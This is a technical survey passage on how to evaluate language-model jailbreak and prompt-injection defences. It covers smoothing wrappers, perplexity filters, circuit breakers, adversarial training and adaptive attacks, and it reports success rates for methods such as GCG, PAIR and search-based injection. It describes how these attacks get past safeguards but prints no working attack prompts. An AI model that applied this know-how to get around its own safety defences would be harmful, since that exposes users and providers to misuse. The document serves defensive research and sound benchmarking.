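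Whether p is low depends on the attack. Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee for SmoothLLM by assuming that an attack string always fails once a certain number of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and found that success fades gradually. For GCG on Llama-2, their fitted curve is

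ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of altered characters. At k = 6 this gives just under 5%, and it never reaches zero. PAIR's prompts hold up better, because a few wrong letters seldom change what a fluent sentence means.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict assumption with a probabilistic one and show how to choose settings that stop an attack with 95% probability. In their threat model, the attacker can't see the random seeds or adapt the prompt during a call, but neither restriction prevents a second call. If the defence holds with exactly 95% probability on each call, independently, an attacker with ten calls has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

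A benchmark therefore has to state whether the randomness changes between calls. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, the paraphraser saves its rewrite of each input, so sending the same prompt again gives the model the same text. That removes the benefit of repeating a prompt, though a small edit would trigger a new paraphrase.

Randomness also affects what a search finds. PAIR may send 90 prompts for one request. If each has a 5% chance of getting through and the calls are independent, at least one will succeed about 99% of the time. The attack then counts as a success, but the winning prompt may be no better than the other 89, and sending it again with fresh randomness would work about one time in twenty. Both figures are useful, since the 99% measures how often an attacker who needs one harmful answer would get it, and the 5% measures how reliably the prompt works.

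The vote also makes progress hard to see. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the prompt is three times as likely to work on each copy, but at least 95% of calls still end in a refusal. A search that uses only the final answer therefore gets little evidence that the new prompt is better. This is another way for a search to stall, and this one also affects black-box attacks.

Robey and colleagues recognised that GCG could not run directly on SmoothLLM, because no gradient passes through the random edits and the vote. They built a differentiable stand-in, optimised attack strings on it and sent the results to SmoothLLM. These strings did no better than strings optimised on the undefended model. The test was a serious attempt to take the defence into account, but it was still a transfer evaluation, because the strings were optimised on the stand-in and only then tried on SmoothLLM. A direct evaluation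 can also use a stand-in to suggest candidates, but the search has to try them on SmoothLLM and use its answers to choose the next ones.

### Perplexity as a rule for every attack

Jain and colleagues could not get GCG past a perplexity filter, which could have meant that the filter was strong or that the optimiser was weak. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give good evidence that the optimiser was weak. They make the filter part of the threat model (the rules for what an attacker may do), so a prompt counts as a jailbreak only if it gets a harmful answer and reads enough like real text.

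They measure this with a table of bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, from a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token w₂ after w₁ is the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times w₁ occurs, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

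PPL = (Π 1/P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7).

A prompt breaks the rule if any window reaches 38,276. The threshold is lenient, since 99.9% of windows from ordinary text fall below it.

Boreiko and colleagues prefer this simple table to a language model partly because it applies the same rule to every target, whereas perplexity under the target model would give each target a different rule. Anyone can also look up which word pairs made a prompt fail. They consider it an advantage that the lookup takes the attacker little compute, since a filter that needs a lot of compute can look strong merely because researchers run out of it.

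The experiments covered five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 requests from HarmBench. Four of the attacks, Prompt with RS, AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR, also appear in the earlier comparisons. The fifth, BEAST, builds readable suffixes by extending the most promising candidates. When the filter is on, the attacks are given its rule and discard candidates that break it. The figures are averages over the ten models.

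| Attack | No filter | Filter added after the search | Filter on during the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt with RS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The 1% for GCG is the mean of the ten rates for individual models. The paper prints an average of 9%, which does not fit them.)

Adding the filter after the search seems to eliminate Prompt with RS and makes AutoDAN the strongest attack. Keeping the filter on during the search restores the original ranking, with Prompt with RS far ahead. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of Prompt with RS is 82% without the filter, 0% when the filter is added afterwards, and 63% when it is on during the search. The filter therefore gives that model some protection, but much less than the replayed prompts suggest. PAIR's average success rate hardly changes,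 because its prompts already read like ordinary text.

A smaller test supports the worry about filters that need a lot of computation. On 50 requests, Prompt with RS succeeded 62% of the time against Llama-2-7B with either the bigram filter or a windowed filter based on the model's own perplexity, compared with 90% with neither. But the typical attack took about four and a half times as much computation against the windowed filter as against the bigram filter. With a tighter limit on computation, the windowed filter might have looked safer than it was.

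The rule works better as a common condition for English-language tests than as a filter for a real service. It rejected only one of the 300 requests in English, but 29% of them when translated into German and 69% in Finnish. A stricter threshold gives more protection but rejects more harmless prompts. With a threshold that 95% of ordinary windows pass, Prompt with RS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B.

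### Attack strings that no text can produce

Some attacks, including GCG, edit the list of token numbers that the model receives rather than the text, and this can produce lists that no user could create by typing. For example, a tokeniser might have one token for "studying" and separate tokens for "study" and "ing". If the search puts the two shorter tokens side by side, the model receives two tokens, but when the attacker sends the same letters as text, the tokeniser may produce the single token instead.

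*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks on open models, catches some token sequences that are impossible to type and that earlier tools missed. Those tools converted only the attack string to text and back to see whether the tokens stayed the same, so they did not catch tokens that merge where the string meets the request or the model's chat format. AdversariaLLM checks the whole conversation at once. Across 3,000 GCG runs, this caught 2% more impossible sequences, and the problem affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were impossible to type.

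An attack can appear to succeed because the experimenter feeds the model a token sequence that would change if it were converted to text and tokenised again. The same error can make an attack look weak if the search settles on sequences that stop working once they are converted to text. Fixing this and other tokenisation mistakes raised GCG's attack success rate by up to 28% on some models.

Paraphrasers and SmoothLLM work on text, so an attack on them has to convert its tokens to text at every query. The complete system then tokenises that text as it would for any user. AdversariaLLM assumes that a defence is part of the model and does not yet directly support wrappers such as SmoothLLM, so its users have to implement the conversion to text and back separately.

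### Defences inside the generation process

SafeDecoding, TERM and the method in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* act while the model generates its answer and leave the saved weights unchanged, so an attack can easily bypass them by accident.

For a black-box attack, the experimenter only has to make sure that the modified generation code produces every answer, including the answers to failed attempts. GCG, a white-box attack, usually computes its objective by running the model's weights directly, without generating an answer, which leaves out any defence in the generation code. The experimenter therefore has to compute the objective with the same altered computation that produces the answers, using several random draws if the defence adds noise. TERM's score builds up as the answer grows, so a calculation that covers only the first few words may miss most of the score's effect.

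An attack library that loads TERM's weights but runs the search with its own code will attack the undefended model. This makes the test a transfer evaluation, even if TERM is on when the judge scores the final answers.

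## Why must a hardened checkpoint be attacked exactly like an undefended model?

With a hardened checkpoint, unlike with TERM, loading the weights loads the defence. An attacker who sends it a prompt deals with nothing except the model. The case for equal treatment follows from this:

1. A benchmark already has code that attacks the undefended model.
2. To test the hardened checkpoint, the experimenter changes which file of weights that code loads.
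3. If everything else stays the same, any difference between the two attack success rates comes from the weights or from chance.
4. If something else changes too, such as the number of tries, the experimenter can't tell which change made the difference.

In symbols, let θ₀ be the undefended weights, θ₁ the hardened weights, and f(θ, P) the answer that a model with weights θ gives to prompt P. Let A(θ, G) be the prompt that the attack finds for request G when it searches on weights θ. The two ASRs are the shares of requests for which

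JUDGE(f(θ₀, A(θ₀, G)), G) = True (undefended)

JUDGE(f(θ₁, A(θ₁, G)), G) = True (hardened)

Each line uses the weights twice, once to search for the attack and once to generate the answer. A transfer evaluation scores f(θ₁, A(θ₀, G)), which uses the hardened weights θ₁ to generate the answer but still searches for the attack on the undefended weights θ₀.

The search for attacks on the hardened checkpoint, θ₁, has to start from scratch, with the same access, starting text, prompt format, decoding, budget, stopping rule and judge as the search on the undefended model, θ₀. Keeping the number of tries equal is easier here than with a wrapper, because both models generate one answer per target call.

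The same reasoning applies when attackers retrain a model to remove its safeguards. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests several defences against this and uses the same attack configuration on the original chat model and the defended checkpoints.

This argument applies only when the evaluator has access to the weights. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues could not measure Claude and Gemini alone because the interfaces included filters they could not switch off. Newer systems have the same problem. In *DACE* (2026), a study of attacks and safety training, GPT-5.5 sits behind an input filter that rejects blatantly harmful prompts, and the reported ASR counts each rejection as a failed attack. Evaluators have to treat such a model as a model with a wrapper, even if its developer has also hardened the weights.

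### How training changes the weights

Circuit breakers and R2D2, the defence that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, use quite different training methods, but both produce an ordinary set of weights.

For circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy through LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights. At step t of T, training reduces

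L = c₁ · ReLU(cos(r(x), r′(x))) + c₂ · ‖r(y) − r′(y)‖

Here x is a harmful text, y is a harmless one, and r and r′ are the internal representations in the original and the trained copy. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so training stops pushing the representations apart once they are orthogonal. The weight c₁ falls from α, a fixed setting, to α/2 during training, while c₂ rises from nearly zero to α/2. Training therefore concentrates at first on disrupting the representations of harmful text, then gives more weight to preserving ordinary behaviour.

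Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, which makes it hard to produce the harmful representations that the first term is meant to change. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the requests from the harmful examples and keep only the harmful answers.

If a developer distributes the adapters as a separate file and the experimenter forgets to load it, the attacks run against the undefended model. Sending plain requests is a quick way to check for this mistake, since Zou and colleagues report that such requests succeeded on 12% of goals with Llama-3 and 1% with the hardened version.

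R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) trains a model against GCG while GCG is attacking it. A single GCG prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, far too long to start from nothing at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 180 attack prompts and repeat this procedure 500 times:

- Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps on the current weights.
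- Train the model to make GCG's target opening less probable and a fixed refusal more probable.
- Train it on ordinary conversations as well, so that it stays useful.

They reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps, to keep the prompts varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

### HarmBench's direct tests

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them in text and the rest with images. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attacks on 33 models. Their judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, agreed with human labels 93% of the time. They limited the main comparison to defences inside the model because testing a filter or other external defence requires an attack designed for it, while a hardened model is easier to test with an existing set of attacks.

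R2D2 was one of the 33 models. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, an open model from 2023, although it is not quite R2D2 before hardening, because Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the Mistral 7B base model using Zephyr's training code. The table gives results for HarmBench's 200 standard requests and its 100 contextual requests, each of which comes with a supporting text such as a personal profile.

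| Attack | Zephyr, standard | R2D2, standard | Zephyr, contextual | R2D2, contextual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 82.7% | 0.5% | 78.5% | 18.3% |
| GCG, suffix from other models | 78.6% | 0.0% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% |

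The third and fourth rows both use GCG suffixes shared between requests, and differ mainly in which models the suffixes were optimised on. The third row uses the target itself, and the fourth uses two Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models. For contextual requests on Zephyr, suffixes from the other models did slightly better than those optimised on Zephyr. On R2D2, suffixes from the other models never worked, while those optimised on R2D2 worked 18.3% of the time. Testing only suffixes from other models would have made R2D2 look completely protected against this attack.

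Even the direct GCG figures make R2D2 look safer than it was. It answered 48% of the contextual requests with no attack, and adding a GCG suffix cut this to 21%. R2D2 was trained on GCG prompts throughout its training run, so it may have learned to refuse text that looks like them. Against PAIR and TAP, which write ordinary sentences, R2D2 was only moderately safer than Zephyr.

Zou and colleagues later compared R2D2 with a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct defended by circuit breakers, again using HarmBench requests. GCG succeeded on 8% of requests against R2D2 and 11% against the circuit-breaker model. PAIR succeeded on 60% and 23%, compared with 70% against Mistral-7B-Instruct without circuit breakers. These are small models from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the robustness of current ones. But they show that an attack has to be run on the hardened weights, and that GCG alone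 is a poor test of a model trained against it.

### When safety training helps the attack

Extra safety training can also raise an attack's success rate. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. They ran each attack separately on both models, using 200 HarmBench requests and ten steps per request. The template attack picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random at each step. The figures are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

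| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

The safety training made PAIR less successful and GCG much more successful. The three-point drop for templates is too small to mean much with 200 requests. The average across the three attacks was 73% before the safety training and 75% after it, which hides both large changes.

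Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the GCG result to SafeRL's training. The developers trained the model on adversarial prompts in natural language, and GCG produces token sequences unlike any of those. This is a good reason to expect no protection against GCG, but it doesn't explain why the model became easier to attack. That would require some further change in how the model responds to odd suffixes.

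Ten steps is also a very short GCG run. With 128 candidates per step, the search tries 1,280 suffixes per request, about 0.5% of the usual 256,000. The result shows that SafeRL can be jailbroken in fewer steps, but a full-length search might narrow or reverse the gap. Sending each plain request with ten random suffixes would show how much of the 67% depends on GCG's gradients.

Reusing prompts from Qwen3-4B could easily have hidden the rise. GCG found a working prompt for 36% of requests on that model. If an experimenter saves those prompts and sends them to SafeRL, the ASR cannot exceed 36%, even if every prompt still works. If only half of them work, the experimenter will report a fall from 36% to 18%, even though a new search on SafeRL succeeds 67% of the time.

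Saving the failed prompts too would remove this ceiling, but the search that produced them was still not run against SafeRL's weights. Nobody has published this replay, so the size of the error is unknown. The one transfer test in *Risk Under Pressure* uses different models. GCG suffixes found by searching against Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded on 99% of requests to that model and 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. There is no result from running GCG directly on Qwen3-8B to compare with the 15%.

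Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked checkpoints from four successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released the weights from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards it for answers that a program can check.

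| Stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was hardest to jailbreak after SFT, and two further rounds of training undid much of the protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts and that rewards for checkable answers may have weakened refusals. These stages are general training rather than jailbreak defences, but they pose the same measurement problem because only the weights change from one stage to the next.

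The template column shows that reusing earlier attack results can mislead even when an attack only chooses among existing templates. If an experimenter had saved the template that worked for each request after SFT and replayed only those after RLVR, the ASR could not have exceeded 50%. The new run reached 90% because it could try other templates on the requests that had failed.

### Unequal treatment by accident

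Few experimenters would knowingly give one model an easier test, but several ordinary shortcuts have that effect.

If an experimenter attacks the undefended model with gradients but the hardened one only through its text output, the hardened model's ASR may be lower because it was never tested with GCG. In the Qwen3 results, the two black-box attacks alone would have made SafeRL look at least as safe as the original model on every test. If the hardened model's weights are available, the attack should use their gradients. Otherwise, the experimenter can also run a black-box attack on the undefended model and compare the two models on that.

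Splitting the attack steps between models is harder to notice. A GCG run might take 490 steps on the undefended model and only the last ten on the hardened one, and the paper could still truthfully report 500 steps per request for both. A full GCG run on 100 requests takes about 33 hours on one A100 at HarmBench's speed, so it is tempting to reuse steps already run on the undefended model.

The text an attack starts from can also affect how often it succeeds. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or other data that the model processes. Against one hardened Llama-3 model, GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 samples when it started from its usual row of exclamation marks, and on 16% when it started from a suffix that had already worked on another sample. The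 difference is only five samples, but an experimenter who used the better start on just one of two models could mistake the gap for a difference in robustness.

A mismatch in prompt format can have a larger effect. Yang and colleagues found that the original test code for two prompt injection defences optimised GCG suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with another. The original evaluation reported an ASR of 15% for a hardened Mistral-7B, while their replication got 88%. Other details of the replication may have contributed, but there is no particular reason to expect suffixes optimised with one template to work with another.

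Decoding settings should be the same for both models, including the length of the answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target generates could shift the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only checks for set phrases, so they fixed the length at 512. Length matters especially for circuit breakers, which let the model begin an answer and then disrupt it. A judge that is given only the first line may count the attack as a success even if the full answer turns into nonsense.

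The judge must also apply the same standard to both models' answers. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes another way of hardening weights, describes a manual check of every successful jailbreak of its defended models. The check overturns the automatic verdict when a response contains nothing a person could act on. This correction is sensible, but it can only lower the defended models' ASR. Unless the undefended models' jailbreaks get the same check, part of the reported improvement may come from stricter judging.

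### Tables that mix saved prompts and new searches

These problems get worse when a table compares hardened checkpoints with wrappers, because different tests are convenient for each. GCG runs directly on a checkpoint but not on SmoothLLM, so one experimenter may run the search on the checkpoint but send saved prompts to the wrapper. Another may replay a public prompt set on several checkpoints but run PAIR directly on a wrapper.

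The following numbers are invented. They show one checkpoint and two wrappers, with the same attack and requests throughout.

| Target | Saved prompts | New search on the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardened checkpoint H | 10% | 40% |
| Wrapper V | 25% | 30% |
| Wrapper W | 20% | 60% |

With a new search on every target, V is the safest against this attack, followed by H and then W. If a benchmark instead tests the checkpoint, H, with saved prompts but attacks the wrappers, V and W, directly, H appears safest at 10%, compared with 30% for V and 60% for W.

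If the table does the reverse, the figures are 40% for H, 25% for V and 20% for W. This ranks H last and W, the weakest of the three defences, first. Each figure is correct for the test used, but neither ranking is right. Using saved prompts throughout would at least apply the same test to all three targets, but would still rank H first and V last.

HarmBench avoids this mixture by giving transferred GCG its own column. The ordinary GCG cell is empty for GPT-4 and other closed models, but readers can compare the transferred results across all models. *AnchorRep* also separates its "self" and "transfer" results. Its main safety test sends every target the same 2,000 GCG prompts from 20 source models, which suits a defence against prompts that transfer between models.

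### What "exactly" should mean

Equal treatment means using the same procedure to produce prompts for both models, even if the resulting prompts differ. PAIR, for instance, will generate different prompts for a hardened model that refuses in a different way. Each model also needs the chat format it was trained with, even if the special tokens differ.

An attack procedure can be the same for every target and still be poorly suited to one of them. *DACE* uses a version of AutoDAN in which the target itself rewrites candidate prompts. Frontier models usually refuse to do this, which lowers AutoDAN's ASR on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A real attacker would use a more compliant model for the rewrites, so the low ASR reflects a poor choice of rewriting model. Using the same separate rewriting model for every target would fix this.

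Numerical settings cause similar trouble, as Schwinn and Simon Geisler showed when they re-examined circuit breakers. They looked at an attack that adjusts the vectors representing the prompt, so its inputs may not correspond to any text. Only someone with the weights could realistically use it, but it is useful for checking claims of very high robustness. In the original tests by Zou and colleagues, its success rate fell from 80% without circuit breakers to 10% with them on Llama-3, and from 92% to 16% on Mistral.

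Schwinn and Geisler found that the attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Its starting text, a row of x's, also worked badly on the hardened models, which would begin the answer as the attacker wanted and then continue with more x's. Replacing the optimiser and the starting text raised the ASR to 52% on Llama-3 and 57% on Mistral with circuit breakers, without extra computation.

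Much of the original gap between the undefended and hardened models thus came from settings that suited only the undefended ones. Schwinn and Geisler then judged 20 responses per request instead of only the final one, which raised the ASR to 100%, though this also gave the attack more chances to succeed. They also ran the revised attack on three models without circuit breakers, and it reached 100% on all of them. Without those extra runs, a reader might have concluded that circuit breakers made the models weaker.

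Default attack settings save compute, can be reproduced by other groups, and leave experimenters less room to choose a favourable result. But developers usually chose them on undefended models, so a hardened checkpoint faces an attack tuned for a different kind of model, and the comparison favours the defence.

Equal tuning is fairer. The experimenter draws up one list of settings S, tries every setting on each model with a separate set of requests, and picks

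s*(θ) = the setting in S with the highest ASR on the tuning requests for weights θ.

The final test runs the attack on new requests, using settings s*(θ₀) for the undefended model and s*(θ₁) for the hardened one. These settings may differ, but the same effort went into tuning the attack against each model. HarmBench supports such a test by reserving 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and it forbids tuning attacks or defences on the test requests. Choosing the best of several settings on the test requests would inflate the ASR, since some settings will do well by luck.

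Tuning five settings on 20 requests takes 100 searches per model, as many as a final test on 100 requests. This is practical for PAIR, but for full-length GCG it adds more than a day of computation per model, so a small group may have to test fewer settings or keep the defaults. In that case, the paper should report both models' results at the default settings and avoid treating a near-zero ASR as evidence of strong protection.

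### Access to intermediate checkpoints

Experimenters sometimes have information about the hardened model that nobody outside the developer's team would have. Developers often save several versions of the weights during training, and these intermediate checkpoints range from nearly undefended to fully hardened. Yang and colleagues used them to audit the final model, because the earlier versions helped the search find a better starting point for the last one.

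Most of their experiments concern prompt injection, but one tests jailbreaks on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned with 2,000 safety examples. GCG's ASR was 56% with access to the final weights alone and 68% with the intermediate checkpoints. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. The score on a stricter measure, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully an answer meets the harmful request, rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

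The ordinary search had 500 steps, while the audit could run up to 1,000 at each of 89 checkpoints, so some of the rise may come from the longer search. Yang and colleagues didn't control for this in the jailbreak test, but in one of the prompt injection tests they gave the ordinary search as many steps as the audit. Its ASR rose only from 6% to 12%, compared with 88% for the audit, so most of the audit's gain in that test came from the checkpoints.

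The attack that reached 68% also assumes a different threat model. An attacker who downloads a hardened model gets its final weights but not its training history. The undefended model has no matching series of partly hardened versions, so the experimenter can't give the attack the same help against both models. The 68% is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses before release, but 56% is the figure to compare with an ordinary attack on the undefended model.

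The boundary is less clear for open models. Yang and colleagues obtained much of the same advantage against a prompt injection defence using only the original and final weights, both of which are often public. An outsider could therefore use such an attack, but because it relies on knowing how this particular checkpoint was made, its ASR needs a separate label from that of a standard search.

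## How far should an attack adapt to the defence?

Yang and colleagues' audit relied on knowing how the developers had trained one particular checkpoint. That makes it an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted for a particular defence. A direct evaluation need not be adaptive. For example, PAIR can run unchanged against SmoothLLM, without any information about the defence being given to its attacker model. An experimenter could adapt the attack by describing the defence to the attacker model, changing what the search optimises, or writing a new attack.

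### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find these changes with gradients, and by 2018 many published defences seemed to stop such attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven worked mainly by depriving the attack of useful gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

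One of these defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell to zero. Adaptive attacks did not defeat the other two defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial examples and performed about as well as their developers had claimed.

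Adaptive tests then became normal, but many were poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the recent defences they chose, though nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. Often the developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without asking what would beat the new one. Other mistakes were harder to spot. One defence had a separate detector for each type of object, but only the detector for the predicted type mattered. The developers' attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, and attacking only the one that mattered cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

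Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They therefore advise developers to base robustness claims on adaptive attacks and move other results to an appendix.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Against SmoothLLM, such an attacker would know the number of copies of the prompt and the voting rule, but not the random changes in the next call. Athalye and colleagues similarly define an adaptive attack as one that starts after the defence is completely specified, may use any knowledge of the defence, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the developers need a new one.

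### Twelve language model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same approach to 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families:

- Gradient-based attacks, for which they used GCG on one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. The scores also update the attacker model's weights. The attacker model receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
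- Search, in which a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization) and circuit breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench requests, the gradient attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time and the reinforcement learning attack 98%. The reinforcement learning attack reached 100% against circuit breakers, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 2.5% for GCG on Llama-3. It used ordinary text, unlike Schwinn and Geisler's earlier attack, but it was not strictly black-box because its score included the probability the model assigned to the harmful answer.

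An undefended model could hardly have a higher attack success rate than 96 to 100%, so these results are strong evidence that neither defence gives much protection against such an attacker. Errors by the automatic judge are a possible worry, especially when the attack trains on the judge's score, so Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand.

The other ten defences are meant to stop prompt injection. Two of them, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, are hardened models, like circuit breakers. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, and the search attack succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta SecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate. Data Sentinel uses a hidden test task to detect injections, but the attacker still made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy.

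Nasr and colleagues tested the remaining seven on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. The fixed attack is a standard template. Usefulness is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completes.

| Prompt injection defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
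| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

(The Protect AI row leaves out some attack tasks that the filter made impossible by accident.)

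PIGuard, a trained filter, blocked the fixed attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but let the search-based attack through in 71% of scenarios. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so it can't be used to compare defences on that model.

Some defences still hindered the search. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell instructions from data, made almost no difference on Gemini but cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, the standard error of that difference is roughly 7 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini, which may well be true, but they have not tested it. PIGuard also made the search harder, but it reduced the model's usefulness by nearly half.

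Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers may not be comparable across defences, because they mostly followed the test set-up in each defence's original paper. PIGuard's 71% and circuit breakers' 100% come from different tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so they don't show that PIGuard is the stronger defence. The rows of the table are easier to compare because they use the same scenarios and search algorithm, but the attacker also saw the filters' scores, which the other defences don't produce.

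### What knowing the defence is worth

The tests of MELON come close to measuring how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a substitute task, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. A search that received answers from the defended system, but no explanation of MELON, succeeded in 76%, and the search succeeded in 95% when it had full knowledge of the design and code.

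Searching against the defended system thus accounted for 53 points of the increase, and knowing the defence accounted for 19. This comparison covers only one defence and one model, and Nasr and colleagues note that results vary widely between runs of their search. Knowing the defence may matter more when the defence gives the search little feedback, as SmoothLLM's vote can. But the result suggests that an experimenter who can't design an attack for a particular defence should still run a general one against the defended system.

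The human competition supports the same conclusion. The organisers did not tell participants whether a defence was present, so the participants could adapt only to what they saw the model do. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares the combined efforts of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

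A scenario counts as a human success even if hardly any attempts work. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, but participants beat both versions. Someone worried about a determined group would look at the 100% success rate across scenarios. Someone worried about casual attempts would look at the submission rates, but these are hard to interpret because different people may have tried each version. On another task, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%).

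### Breaking a defence and ranking it

Suppose a researcher spends three months designing an attack for defence A and reaches an ASR of 90%, while PAIR with its usual settings reaches 30% against defence B. If A's developers had claimed that it stops nearly all jailbreaks, the first result would be enough to show that they were wrong. The two results don't show that B is safer than A, because three months of work on B might also have produced an ASR of 90%.

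The researcher cannot use the two figures to rank the attacks either, having never run both attacks on the same target. Running the new attack on B may not help, because an attack built around one defence's mechanism may have nothing to exploit in another defence. Researchers need tailored attacks like this to make claims about the worst case, but they can only rank attacks that make sense on every target.

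The case for unlimited adaptation is that attackers choose their method after the defender has committed to a design. They need only one method that works, and they can keep looking for years. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on computation. If attacks on two defences succeed equally often, they do not count one defence as more robust just because attacks on it take ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. This is persuasive for jailbreaks because one person can pay for the search and share the prompt with many others. But trying harder with familiar techniques may not be enough. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that an evaluation of prompt injection can overstate robustness if it omits a technique, however well it adapts the others.

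Testing against a fixed, realistic attacker makes the most sense when a company has to choose a defence now. Most people who try to jailbreak its service will have an ordinary account, no technical description of the defence and limited patience. Luo and Han test defences against roughly this kind of black-box attacker. They mention that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break the rules, which would make thousands of attempts from one account unrealistic. Using the same attacks on every defence also prevents a researcher from making a rival defence look bad by putting more effort into attacking it.

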